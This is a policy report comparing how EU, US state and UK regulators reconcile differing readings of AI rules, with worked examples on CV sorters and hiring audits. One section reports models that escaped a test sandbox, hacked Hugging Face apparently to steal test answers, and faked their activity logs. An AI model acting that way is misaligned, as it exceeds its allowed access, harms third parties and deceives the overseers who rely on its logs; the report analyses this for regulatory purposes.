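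Other providers would therefore need the Commission's reasons. Article 81 requires the Commission to send its decision to Austria and inform the other authorities, but not to publish it, whereas the AI Office has to publish its own decisions against companies. Authorities could also read the word "appropriate" differently. After a decision in Austria's favour, Portugal might ask for a better manual and argue that this restricts the system enough.

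### Wrong classes and faulty standards

A provider may decide that its hiring tool isn't high-risk. The Act allows this for some listed uses if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Suppose a company sells a tool that converts CVs into a common format. The company has to document its assessment and register the tool in an EU database. Austria's authority then notices that the tool also puts the applicants with the most recent experience first, and regards this as ranking.

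Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, the authority checks the provider's classification against the Act and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the tool is high-risk, it sets a deadline for the provider to meet the high-risk duties. A provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it chose the wrong class to avoid those duties. If the provider still doesn't take adequate action, the authority restricts the tool and notifies the other authorities, as in the CV case. Another authority can then object, and the Commission can settle the dispute. This route is useful for disagreements about scope, which experience alone won't settle.

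For AI in regulated products, any equivalent procedure in the product's legislation replaces the AI Act's procedure for settling disagreements, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. A disagreement about software that dispatches lift cars would probably be settled under lift law, and one about software that finds fractures under medical device law.

Austria's complaint could also concern a harmonised standard. Suppose the standard tells providers to compare the shares of men and women on the shortlist, and the CV company did exactly that. Authorities presume that it meets the matching requirement, but Austria can argue that the standard is inadequate. An authority has to give the cause of the breach in its notification. Springlex's *Article 79*, a copy of the law by a Swedish consultancy, lists four possible causes:

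- use of a prohibited practice
- failure to meet the high-risk requirements
- shortcomings in a harmonised standard or in the Commission's own technical specifications
- breach of the transparency rules

If the Commission upholds the ban and finds the standard at fault, it must start a separate procedure under the EU's standardisation law. Through that procedure, it can restrict or withdraw the standard's official recognition. Doing so would affect every provider that relied on the standard and could change the tests for a whole industry. The CV company would lose its market even though it had followed the standard.

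Austria could instead accept that the CV sorter complies with the Act but say it is still too risky. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, the authority consults the fundamental rights bodies and orders the company to remove the risk. The Commission reviews the order even if nobody objects and can propose a different measure, but it has no fixed deadline. An authority that distrusts a standard can therefore ban the system, which leads to a ruling, with a six-month limit, only if somebody disputes the ban, or it can use Article 82, which always leads to a ruling but may take much longer.

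### When an authority does nothing

All these procedures begin with an authority acting against a system. Suppose the CV sorter is on sale only in Portugal, where the authority has accepted the test report. If Austria's authority thinks that was a mistake, it can't object, because Portugal hasn't taken a measure, and it can't ban the sorter, because the sorter isn't on sale in Austria.

Under the AI Act, an authority that clears a company notifies nobody, so the procedure can directly correct decisions that are too strict but corrects ones that are too lenient only by chance. In data protection, by contrast, a lead authority has to send the other authorities its draft decision even if it wants to clear the company.

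The Commission can open a case under Article 81 only against a national measure, so it can't use that power if Portugal takes none. It can propose a joint investigation, but it can't make Portugal join. Its remaining option is to take Portugal to the Court of Justice for failing to apply the Act, because Article 79 obliges an authority to evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. However, such cases usually take years, and Portugal could reply that it examined the CV sorter and found nothing wrong.

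The gap is narrower if the company also sells the CV sorter in Austria. Austria can then impose a ban, and Portugal has to object or follow it. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which Article 74 extends to AI systems, also requires authorities to presume that a product breaks the rules once another authority has found that it does, unless their own investigation reached the opposite conclusion. This presumption applies to an authority that never examined the CV sorter, but not to Portugal's, which did. An authority can also ask another to take enforcement measures, but the other can refuse on certain grounds.

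One strict authority in a large market could therefore bring many of the products sold across the EU before the Commission. The procedure offers much less protection against a lenient reading of the obligations for a system used in only one country, such as software that ranks applicants for a national housing benefit.

### The procedure in older product laws

The AI Act copies this safeguard procedure from a 2008 template for EU product laws. By 2022, lawmakers had aligned 23 laws with the template, including those on toys, lifts and electrical equipment, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022). The evaluation covers 2014 to 2020 and focuses on how closely product laws follow the template, how companies and outside assessors check products, and whether the CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, is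 credible. It leaves out the general rules on market surveillance, which the Commission had evaluated separately and lawmakers have since replaced. It is therefore better evidence of why readings differed than of how well the Commission settled disputes between authorities.

Before 2008, many EU product laws used terms such as "manufacturer" and "placing on the market" without defining them, and others defined them differently. Outdoor machinery came under four directives at once. Countries also interpreted the rules on a manufacturer's declaration differently, which hindered trade. The 2008 template for such laws introduced a set of common definitions, much of which the AI Act has adopted. Shared definitions help authorities agree on who has to test a tool that sorts CVs, but not on how much testing is enough.

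A lawnmower dispute gives some idea of how the Commission uses its power. In 2015 it upheld Latvia's ban on a model made by an Italian company, and in 2017 the General Court rejected the company's challenge. That case arose under an older version of the procedure, in which the Commission reviewed every national ban. Under the AI Act, it normally reviews only disputed bans. This saves work, but when nobody objects to a ban, other authorities have no reasoned Commission decision to follow.

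One dispute over a lawnmower is weak evidence of how disputes over AI will go. Better evidence would include how often authorities object to each other's bans, how long the Commission takes to decide, and how often it sides with the stricter country. With that information, AI providers could judge whether to plan for six months or much longer.

### Financial supervisors as AI authorities

Some of the authorities in these disputes will be bank and insurance supervisors. Under Article 74, they check the high-risk AI systems that regulated financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with their financial services. This would cover a bank's credit-scoring system but presumably not the software it uses to hire cashiers.

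A member state can name another authority if it ensures coordination. A bank supervisor could therefore oversee a credit scorer in one country while a telecoms regulator oversees the same scorer in another, and the two could judge its accuracy by different standards.

If these authorities disagree about the AI Act, the Commission decides through the Act's safeguard procedure. The Act does not give the European Banking Authority power to settle such a case by binding mediation. The European Central Bank has a smaller role. National supervisors of banks in the euro area's supervisory system should tell it about anything in their AI checks that might matter to a bank's soundness. They might not think this includes a credit-scoring system that discriminates but predicts defaults well.

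### Guidance and cooperation

Authorities can also try to agree before one of them bans anything. Austria could raise the CV sorter in the AI Board's subgroup for market surveillance, which serves as the authorities' cooperation group. The group might produce a common position in a few weeks, but it cannot impose one and has no set timetable.

Joint investigations are a more formal option. Article 74 lets national authorities or the Commission propose one for a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in at least two member states, and the AI Office helps to coordinate it. For example, Austria and Portugal could run the same test on ten CV sorters and review the results together. This would expose a disagreement about evidence before either authority had defended its position in public. But the authorities don't have to reach the same conclusion, and one with a lenient reading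 can decline to take part.

By late 2026, the softer tools had mostly produced documents. The European Commission opened a help desk and an information website in October 2025 (*Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). Another Commission document lists a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, guidelines, templates and the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies that want to prepare early. The law firm COBALT reports that the Commission has also published guidelines on transparency, and that there is a voluntary code for marking AI-made content. The AI Board's output includes its 2025 guidance on medical devices, written with the device authorities.

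These documents do little to settle how much the maker of a CV sorter must foresee. The Commission is due to write guidelines on the requirements for risk management, data and accuracy, but the European Union's 2026 amendments set no date for them. It must publish guidelines on combining the Act with product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The second deadline is three months before the duties of a CV sorter's maker begin.

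The amendments made uniformity harder in one respect. The original Act empowered the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. Lawmakers removed that power and asked for guidance with a voluntary template, saying that providers need flexibility. A binding template would have prevented arguments about what a plan must contain, though a voluntary one may suit providers. National authorities can also publish their own guidance. They should take the Board's and the Commission's advice into account, but only "as appropriate".

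The rules on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision, are firmer. To avoid fragmentation, the Commission must adopt binding common principles for running them. The amendments extend these principles to governance and the role of data protection authorities. Member states can also run a sandbox together, which seems the easiest way for Austria and Portugal to agree on a test for CV sorters before any company depends on it. If Portugal runs one alone, its report on a company's tests should count in the company's favour elsewhere, but Austria can still ask for more evidence.

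### One supervisor for some systems

Lawmakers can avoid disagreements between authorities by letting only one of them decide. The original Act did this for general-purpose models and partly for systems built on them. An earlier text of *Article 75* gave the AI Office supervisory powers over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the underlying model.

The 2026 amendments made the AI Office's competence over such systems exclusive and extended it to cases where two companies in the same corporate group develop the model and the system. They also added systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under its platform law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly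 gave itself more time. That is fair about the safeguard procedure, since lawmakers left Articles 79 to 82 unchanged, but the new Article 75 moves supervision of some of the most widely used AI systems from national authorities to the Commission.

Some invented products show where the boundary lies.

| Product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| CV sorter that OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
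| CV sorter that a small company builds on OpenAI's model | National authorities |
| CV sorter built into LinkedIn, a very large platform | AI Office |
| Credit scorer that a bank builds on its own general-purpose model | National financial supervisor |
| Fracture software that Google builds on its own model | National authority for medical devices |

The last two rows fall under exceptions to the rule for systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also built the model. Under these exceptions, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also supervise systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves. The rule for very large platforms has no such exceptions.

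Exclusive competence removes conflicts over a single provider, but two supervisors may still read the same duty differently. The AI Office might require OpenAI to test who ends up below the cut-off while Portugal doesn't require this of the small company, although both products do the same job. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. The Commission would therefore both supervise OpenAI and decide a dispute between Austria and Portugal, and it could reduce the risk of conflicting readings by applying the same one in both cases. However, national authorities would have no neutral referee in a disagreement with the AI Office.

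Employers that use OpenAI's CV sorter also remain under national supervision, unless they belong to OpenAI's corporate group. Austria's authority might blame an employer for letting recruiters rely on a cut-off, while the AI Office blames OpenAI for failing to foresee that they would. Authorities may also disagree about which of them supervises a system. If the small company retrained OpenAI's model heavily enough to count as the provider of a new model, the AI Office would take over supervision of its CV sorter.

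A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can send the AI Office a reasoned request, with the facts and the provisions at issue. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it only has to state whether it intends to use its powers or explain why it won't. If it declines, Article 75 gives the national authority no appeal and no power to ban the system temporarily. Norway's data protection authority, by contrast, could temporarily ban Meta's behavioural advertising in Norway.

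Information mostly flows from the AI Office to national authorities. Before the AI Office restricts a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority. Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an incident happened in Austria and the provider's representative was in Ireland, the Irish authority would therefore be informed first.

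The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, accept binding promises from companies and impose fines. The amendments require "adequate resources" for this work but don't specify how many staff, and in August 2026 the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The Office can ask national authorities to investigate on its behalf, borrow their experts with their consent, and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. These arrangements should help, but they depend partly on national authorities with few AI specialists to spare.

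The Commission has six months to judge a national ban, but the AI Office has no comparable deadline for its own investigations. The amendments only give it five years to impose a fine, counted, for a continuing breach, from when it ends. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported in October that draft rules would let any of six investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company that disputes the AI Office's reading of a testing duty could therefore wait years for a decision and replace the system several times in the meantime. The draft would also let companies see the case file only through outside advisers.

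## Voluntary alignment among US states and UK regulators

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and large parts of them are identical. Nobody can decide what the shared wording means in all three states, because each state's courts have the final say only on their own state's law. The US has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, the only supervisor of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The states can still copy each other's laws, accept compliance with the same federal standard, or have their attorneys general work together. British regulators, who apply different laws to the same companies, have tried giving joint advice.

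### Three laws from one template

The template is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

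New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced the original text with one close to California's. The Illinois General Assembly followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

In all three states, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside assessors. The laws leave the details to the company, which can face a fine for breaking its own rules.

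| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for a missed report | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
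| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Most of these differences are in the text of the laws. A developer that informs New York on the third day and California on the fourteenth has followed two different rules, and the two authorities may agree on what both rules mean. The requirements for the framework differ more subtly. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" risks, while the other two states require it to describe how the company "approaches" them. A vague framework might satisfy California but not New York, depending on how much weight New York's office gives the extra words.

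The definition of a "critical safety incident", which triggers the duty to report, is the same in all three states. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
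- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or a model escaping its developer's control. If two states disagree about whether an event meets this definition, they must be reading it differently.

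### A model that broke out of a test

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the definition. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from attacking switched off. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetches software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

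Only California's law was in force. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

That is clearly right for two of the four kinds of incident, since nobody died or was injured. It is less clear for the second kind, harm from a catastrophic risk. The hack was the type of incident the definition describes, an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that had escaped its developer's control. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the damage reaches the definition's $1 billion threshold, and there was no sign of that much damage, although one could argue that any harm from such an attack counts.

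The fourth kind, deception, leaves the most room for disagreement. An investigation by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research found that the AI agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive the developer. But the investigators published this in late August, after the hearing, so the emergency office may have taken its position without knowing about it. A spokesperson later defended the position in general terms, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

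KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so on a literal reading, the exclusion does not cover a model that fakes its logs during such a test. A supervisor could argue that a hacking test invites trickery of every sort, so the exclusion should cover faked logs too.

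The supervisor would also have to decide whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify a baseline. A model that attacks a third party's servers without being instructed to seems more dangerous than its developer had assumed, but it may be no more dangerous than the previous model, which nobody had tested in the same way.

New York and Illinois could answer each of these questions differently from California. New York would also have to decide whether its law applies, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. An unreleased model on servers in Texas might fall outside the law until it breaks into a computer in New York, when it would arguably be operating there.

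Suppose something similar happens in 2028, when all three laws apply in full. On 10 March a developer's engineers establish that a model broke into another company and faked its logs. On 20 March the developer's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident. If the lawyers are right, the deadlines depend on the date from which they are counted.

| State | Report due if the clock starts on 10 March | Report due if it starts on 20 March |
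|---|---|---|
| California | 25 March | 4 April |
| New York | 13 March | 23 March |
| Illinois | 13 March | Not allowed |

California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, which could mean discovering the event itself or its legal significance. Illinois counts from the day the developer knows enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a slow legal review does not delay the count. New York's law mentions both a reasonable belief and a "determination" by the developer, joined by "or", and does not make clear whether the earlier one applies. A cautious developer would report to all four offices by 13 March. The shortest deadline and the broadest reading may therefore set the standard for companies that want to be safe, although a company that prefers not to report can still argue for a narrower reading.

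### Copying another state's law

Copying let three large states adopt nearly the same definitions in just over nine months, less time than the European Data Protection Board needed to respond to Denmark's first guidance on AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as an emerging common model for state regulation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, called it a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. A company can write one framework for all three states instead of a separate one for each.

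New York accepted weaker penalties to achieve this uniformity. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final limits are a tenth of those amounts. The original also required yearly safety reviews. Still, copying doesn't always lead to the mildest version, since New York kept its 72-hour deadline and Illinois added audits.

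A state that copies another state's law also copies its flaws. Illinois adopted California's definition when its governor signed SB 315, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that made the definition's weakness obvious. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws and argues that California still has to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. After the break-in, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

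If California changes its definition, the other two states don't have to follow. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's technology department must annually review the definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and developers the law covers. The required review doesn't cover the definition of an incident. New York could act sooner, because its new office can write rules and require additional reporting. It might, for example, ask developers to report every escape from a sandbox, even if nobody was hurt. That would resolve the uncertainty for developers only in New York.

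Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the states read the shared definition alike. Each state must publish yearly incident figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but the figures must be anonymous and aggregated. If California reports two incidents and New York five, readers won't know whether the offices interpret the definition differently or developers told them different things. The states may also have few incidents to count at first. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

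### Accepting a federal standard

The three laws also let a developer follow a federal standard in place of some or all of the state's own rules. In California, the emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated standard meets the state's reporting duty by complying with it, and breaks California law if it fails to comply.

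New York has nearly the same clause, but it requires developers to send the state's office a copy of each federal report. California's clause doesn't, so California might know less about incidents after designating a standard than it did before.

Illinois goes further. It requires its agency to designate at least one federal standard, and a developer that follows that standard complies with the whole act, including the framework and audit requirements. To qualify, the federal standard must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require equivalent independent audits.

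These conditions mean that one federal standard might satisfy some states and not others.

| Federal standard | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 10 days, no audit | Could accept | Probably too slow | Too slow, and no audit |
| Report within 72 hours, no audit | Could accept | Could accept | No audit |
| Report within 72 hours, yearly independent audit, equivalent risk rules | Could accept | Could accept | Could accept |

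Each state also decides for itself what "substantially equivalent" means. If a federal agency counted the 72 hours from a developer's final determination, New York might accept the rule and Illinois might refuse it.

Even voluntary federal guidance can qualify for designation by California. In October 2026, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump. If that framework contained strict enough rules on reporting, California could designate it. A developer that chose to comply through the framework could then face a state fine for breaking guidance that the federal government doesn't enforce. This is a clever way to align with a federal government that prefers voluntary rules, but it depends on that government writing specific guidance.

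### Congress and the White House

A federal law could replace the state laws altogether, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress had not passed such a law as of early December 2026. The news site Transformer described three major proposals on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. If one passed, developers would have a federal supervisor as well as state ones, and the states would probably have federal rules worth designating.

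The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. According to IAPP, an executive order in late 2025 called for the Justice Department to sue over such laws and for cuts to states' federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on judges and on how much each state needs the money. New York and Illinois went ahead with their AI laws anyway, and fear of lawsuits may have encouraged states to use an existing text.

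### Attorneys general

Only a state's attorney general can sue over a missed incident report, so three attorneys general could align much of the enforcement by agreeing on which cases to bring. State attorneys general have long worked together on cases against large companies. In 1998, the attorneys general of 46 states settled with the biggest cigarette makers and obtained the same advertising limits in all of those states. A joint settlement with an AI developer could likewise commit it to one set of safeguards everywhere. That would be firmer than copied wording because the developer would have agreed to specific terms. But a settlement requires the developer's consent and usually comes after the harm.

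The laws let some states share incident reports more easily than others. New York's office can pass them to "other governmental entities". California and Illinois list their own legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The last category could be read to include agencies of other states, but a cautious official might not send a confidential report to New York on that basis.

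California has acted on its own so far in the Hugging Face case. According to Duball, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and then subpoenaed OpenAI. In November, Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta had sued the company, blaming the hack on its lack of safeguards. The suit means that a court may examine the incident even though the reporting rule didn't cover it. Bonta may still agree with the emergency office, since a company can be at fault for a hack that it had no duty to report.

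### Joint advice in the United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law, so its regulators apply the laws they already enforce to AI. Four of them belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which can't overrule its members: the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, and Ofcom for communications.

In April 2024 the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot. A company with a new product that concerned at least two of the forum's member regulators could send in a question and receive one answer. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) describes the advice as free and informal.

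Suppose a company wants a chatbot to read customers' bank transactions and suggest cheaper loans. The financial regulator might want the company to keep records of the conversations for a long time, to check for bad advice, while the data protection regulator wants it to delete personal data as soon as it can. If the company asked them separately, it could get two sensible answers that are hard to follow together. A joint answer could suggest how long to keep the records and which details to remove.

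This mostly remedies overlap rather than divergence. The main exception is competition law, which the financial and communications regulators can enforce alongside the competition authority. Formal rules assign each competition case to one authority.

In its October 2025 evaluation, the forum concluded that a hub run by several regulators can offer significant value to companies and regulators, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) groups the lessons under outcomes, recruiting companies, and building the service, and the forum is using them to plan its next phase. However, the forum was judging its own service, and companies that volunteer their plans to four regulators are probably more careful than most. Comparing the hub's answers with what the regulators later required of the same companies would provide stronger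 evidence.

Regulators can give informal advice early, before a company has built the product and before any of them has defended a position in public. Because the advice is informal, a regulator can also change its mind, and a company that followed the advice has limited protection. The forum doesn't include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces Britain's discrimination law. The maker of a CV sorter could have asked the hub how to handle applicants' data, but would have had to ask elsewhere how much bias is unlawful.

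## What developers test for when readings differ

Before the maker of the CV sorter can test anything, somebody has to turn the law into instructions an engineer can follow. Buscemi and colleagues call this translation mapping and think it is the real difficulty. Going from the law to a finished record takes five steps, and the Austrian and Portuguese authorities could disagree about any of them.

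| Step | The company's choice | A possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reading | Recruiters will foreseeably use a cut-off | Portugal thinks the manual's instructions make this unforeseeable |
| Risk list | Women may fall below the cut-off more often than men | Austria adds older applicants and people with career breaks |
| Test design | Compare the shares above the cut-off in 5,000 old applications | Austria wants a trial with working recruiters |
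| Pass mark | The lower share is at least 80% of the higher one | Austria wants 90% |
| Record | A ten-page report | Austria wants the raw results for every version |

Disagreements near the top of the table cause the company the most trouble. If it adopts Portugal's legal reading, it never designs a test of the cut-off, so it has nothing to show Austria later. If the authorities disagree only about the pass mark, it can check one result against both marks. Buscemi and colleagues add that when each company does this translation its own way, the results are hard to compare across companies, sectors or countries.

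### Ways to respond to a disagreement

The most cautious response is to run every test that any authority wants. This is often affordable because the demands overlap. It becomes expensive when each authority adds its own test, and impossible when the demands conflict, for example when one authority wants long logs and another wants short ones.

A company with less money can follow the authority most likely to inspect it and hope the other never does. It can also look for a lenient forum, as a device maker does when it picks an undemanding notified body, or stay out of a strict country.

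A developer can also write an argument instead of running a test. Five pages arguing that recruiters will follow the manual cost less than a trial with recruiters. Such a document can be legitimate, because explaining why a risk is remote is a normal part of risk management. But an authority without engineers may accept the explanation only because nobody there can check it.

### An invented example with three tests

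The following example compares these responses using made-up numbers. Test T1 checks whether rewording a CV changes its score, T2 compares men and women at the cut-off, and T3 is a trial with working recruiters. They cost €20,000, €30,000 and €40,000 respectively. Supervisor A demands T1 and T2, while supervisor B demands T2 and T3. A inspects the company with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2, and failing either inspection costs €100,000.

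| Whom the company satisfies | Tests | Cost of tests | Expected cost of failing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 8 |
| A | T1, T2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B | T2, T3 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Both | T1, T2, T3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The cheapest choice is to satisfy A and drop T3, because T3 would cost 4 and reduce the expected loss by only 2. If B inspects with probability *q*, satisfying A alone has an expected cost of 5 + 10*q*, so T3 is worthwhile only when *q* exceeds 0.4. The company would drop all three tests if A's probability of inspecting fell below 0.5.

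This calculation doesn't depend on the harm that T3 could prevent, so the company would drop the trial whether it protected ten applicants or ten thousand.

The example assumes that the company knows the chances of inspection, cares only about its average cost, and passes an inspection whenever it has run the required tests. A cautious company might pay 9 to be sure of avoiding a loss of 10. The example also leaves out lawsuits, reputation and conscience, each of which would give the company more reason to run T3.

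The other responses make sense with different numbers. Leaving B's market is cheaper than staying if the company earns less than 2 there. A document that costs 1 is worth writing if B is more likely than not to accept it in place of T3. The company would run the trial if failing B's inspection cost more than 20. Failure could cost that much under the EU AI Act, because if one country bans a product and nobody objects, the other countries must restrict it too.

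Suppose A and B now agree that the duty requires T2 and T3. The tests cost 7 and skipping them costs an expected 8, so the company runs the trial. B is no more likely to inspect than before, but A now enforces T3 as well when it inspects.

But a common reading doesn't always help. If the supervisors combine their demands, the company faces three tests that cost 9 in total, and it is better off running none and risking an expected loss of 8. To prevent this, the supervisors would have to raise the penalty above 11.25 or inspect more often. If they settle on A's original list, no supervisor requires T3 anymore. A common reading strengthens enforcement of the tests on the agreed list, which may leave out the most important one.

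### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias tests of hiring software since July 2023, so it offers some evidence of what companies do. Employers that use certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds large differences.

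The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

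This gap probably isn't a conflict of readings, though it looks like one. The Comptroller blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, which suggests that it wasn't defending a different interpretation. The 17 problems are also only potential breaches.

For an employer, though, a superficial review has the same effect as a lenient reading. An inspection was also unlikely, because the department relied on complaints and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The invented company would have run no tests under these conditions.

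For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They searched in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

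These numbers don't prove that the rest broke the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. The CV sorter's manual tells recruiters to treat the score as one consideration among several, which would give a New York employer a good argument that the law doesn't apply, but nobody outside the company can check how much weight recruiters really give the score.

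Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped doing so for New York jobs. That may have spared applicants a biased tool, or it may have left them with biased recruiters whom nobody audits.

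Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. Federal regulators generally treat a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. An employer that published such a figure would comply with the city's law, but a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use the figure in a case against it. The city's fine for a missing audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and losing a discrimination case could cost more.

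Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people involved in these audits, and some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and never published it. Selective publication would explain the high ratios, but so would employers with better tools being more willing to be audited. The published reports aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

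### What the New York auditors measured

The central measure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Auditors still interpret it in different ways, although it looks much more precise than "reasonably foreseeable".

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) analysed 116 audits from 44 reports. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio exceeded 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The paper found that the auditors mostly disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group.

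Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 60%, a large group 50% and another large group 42%.

| Comparison group | Small group's ratio | Ratio of the group selected at 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Small group, 60% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Large group, 50% | 1.20 | 0.84 |

With the same applicants and formula, the tool falls below the four-fifths threshold under one reading and meets it under the other. The confusion is understandable because the law lets auditors leave out results for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

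Missing data can matter even more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. If *s* of *a* known women advanced and *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the women's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

on the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants are women. With 40 of 100 known women selected and 50 applicants unknown, the rate could be anything from 27% to 60%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 on this assumption. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. Even the lower figure is high enough to make a confident claim of fairness unwise.

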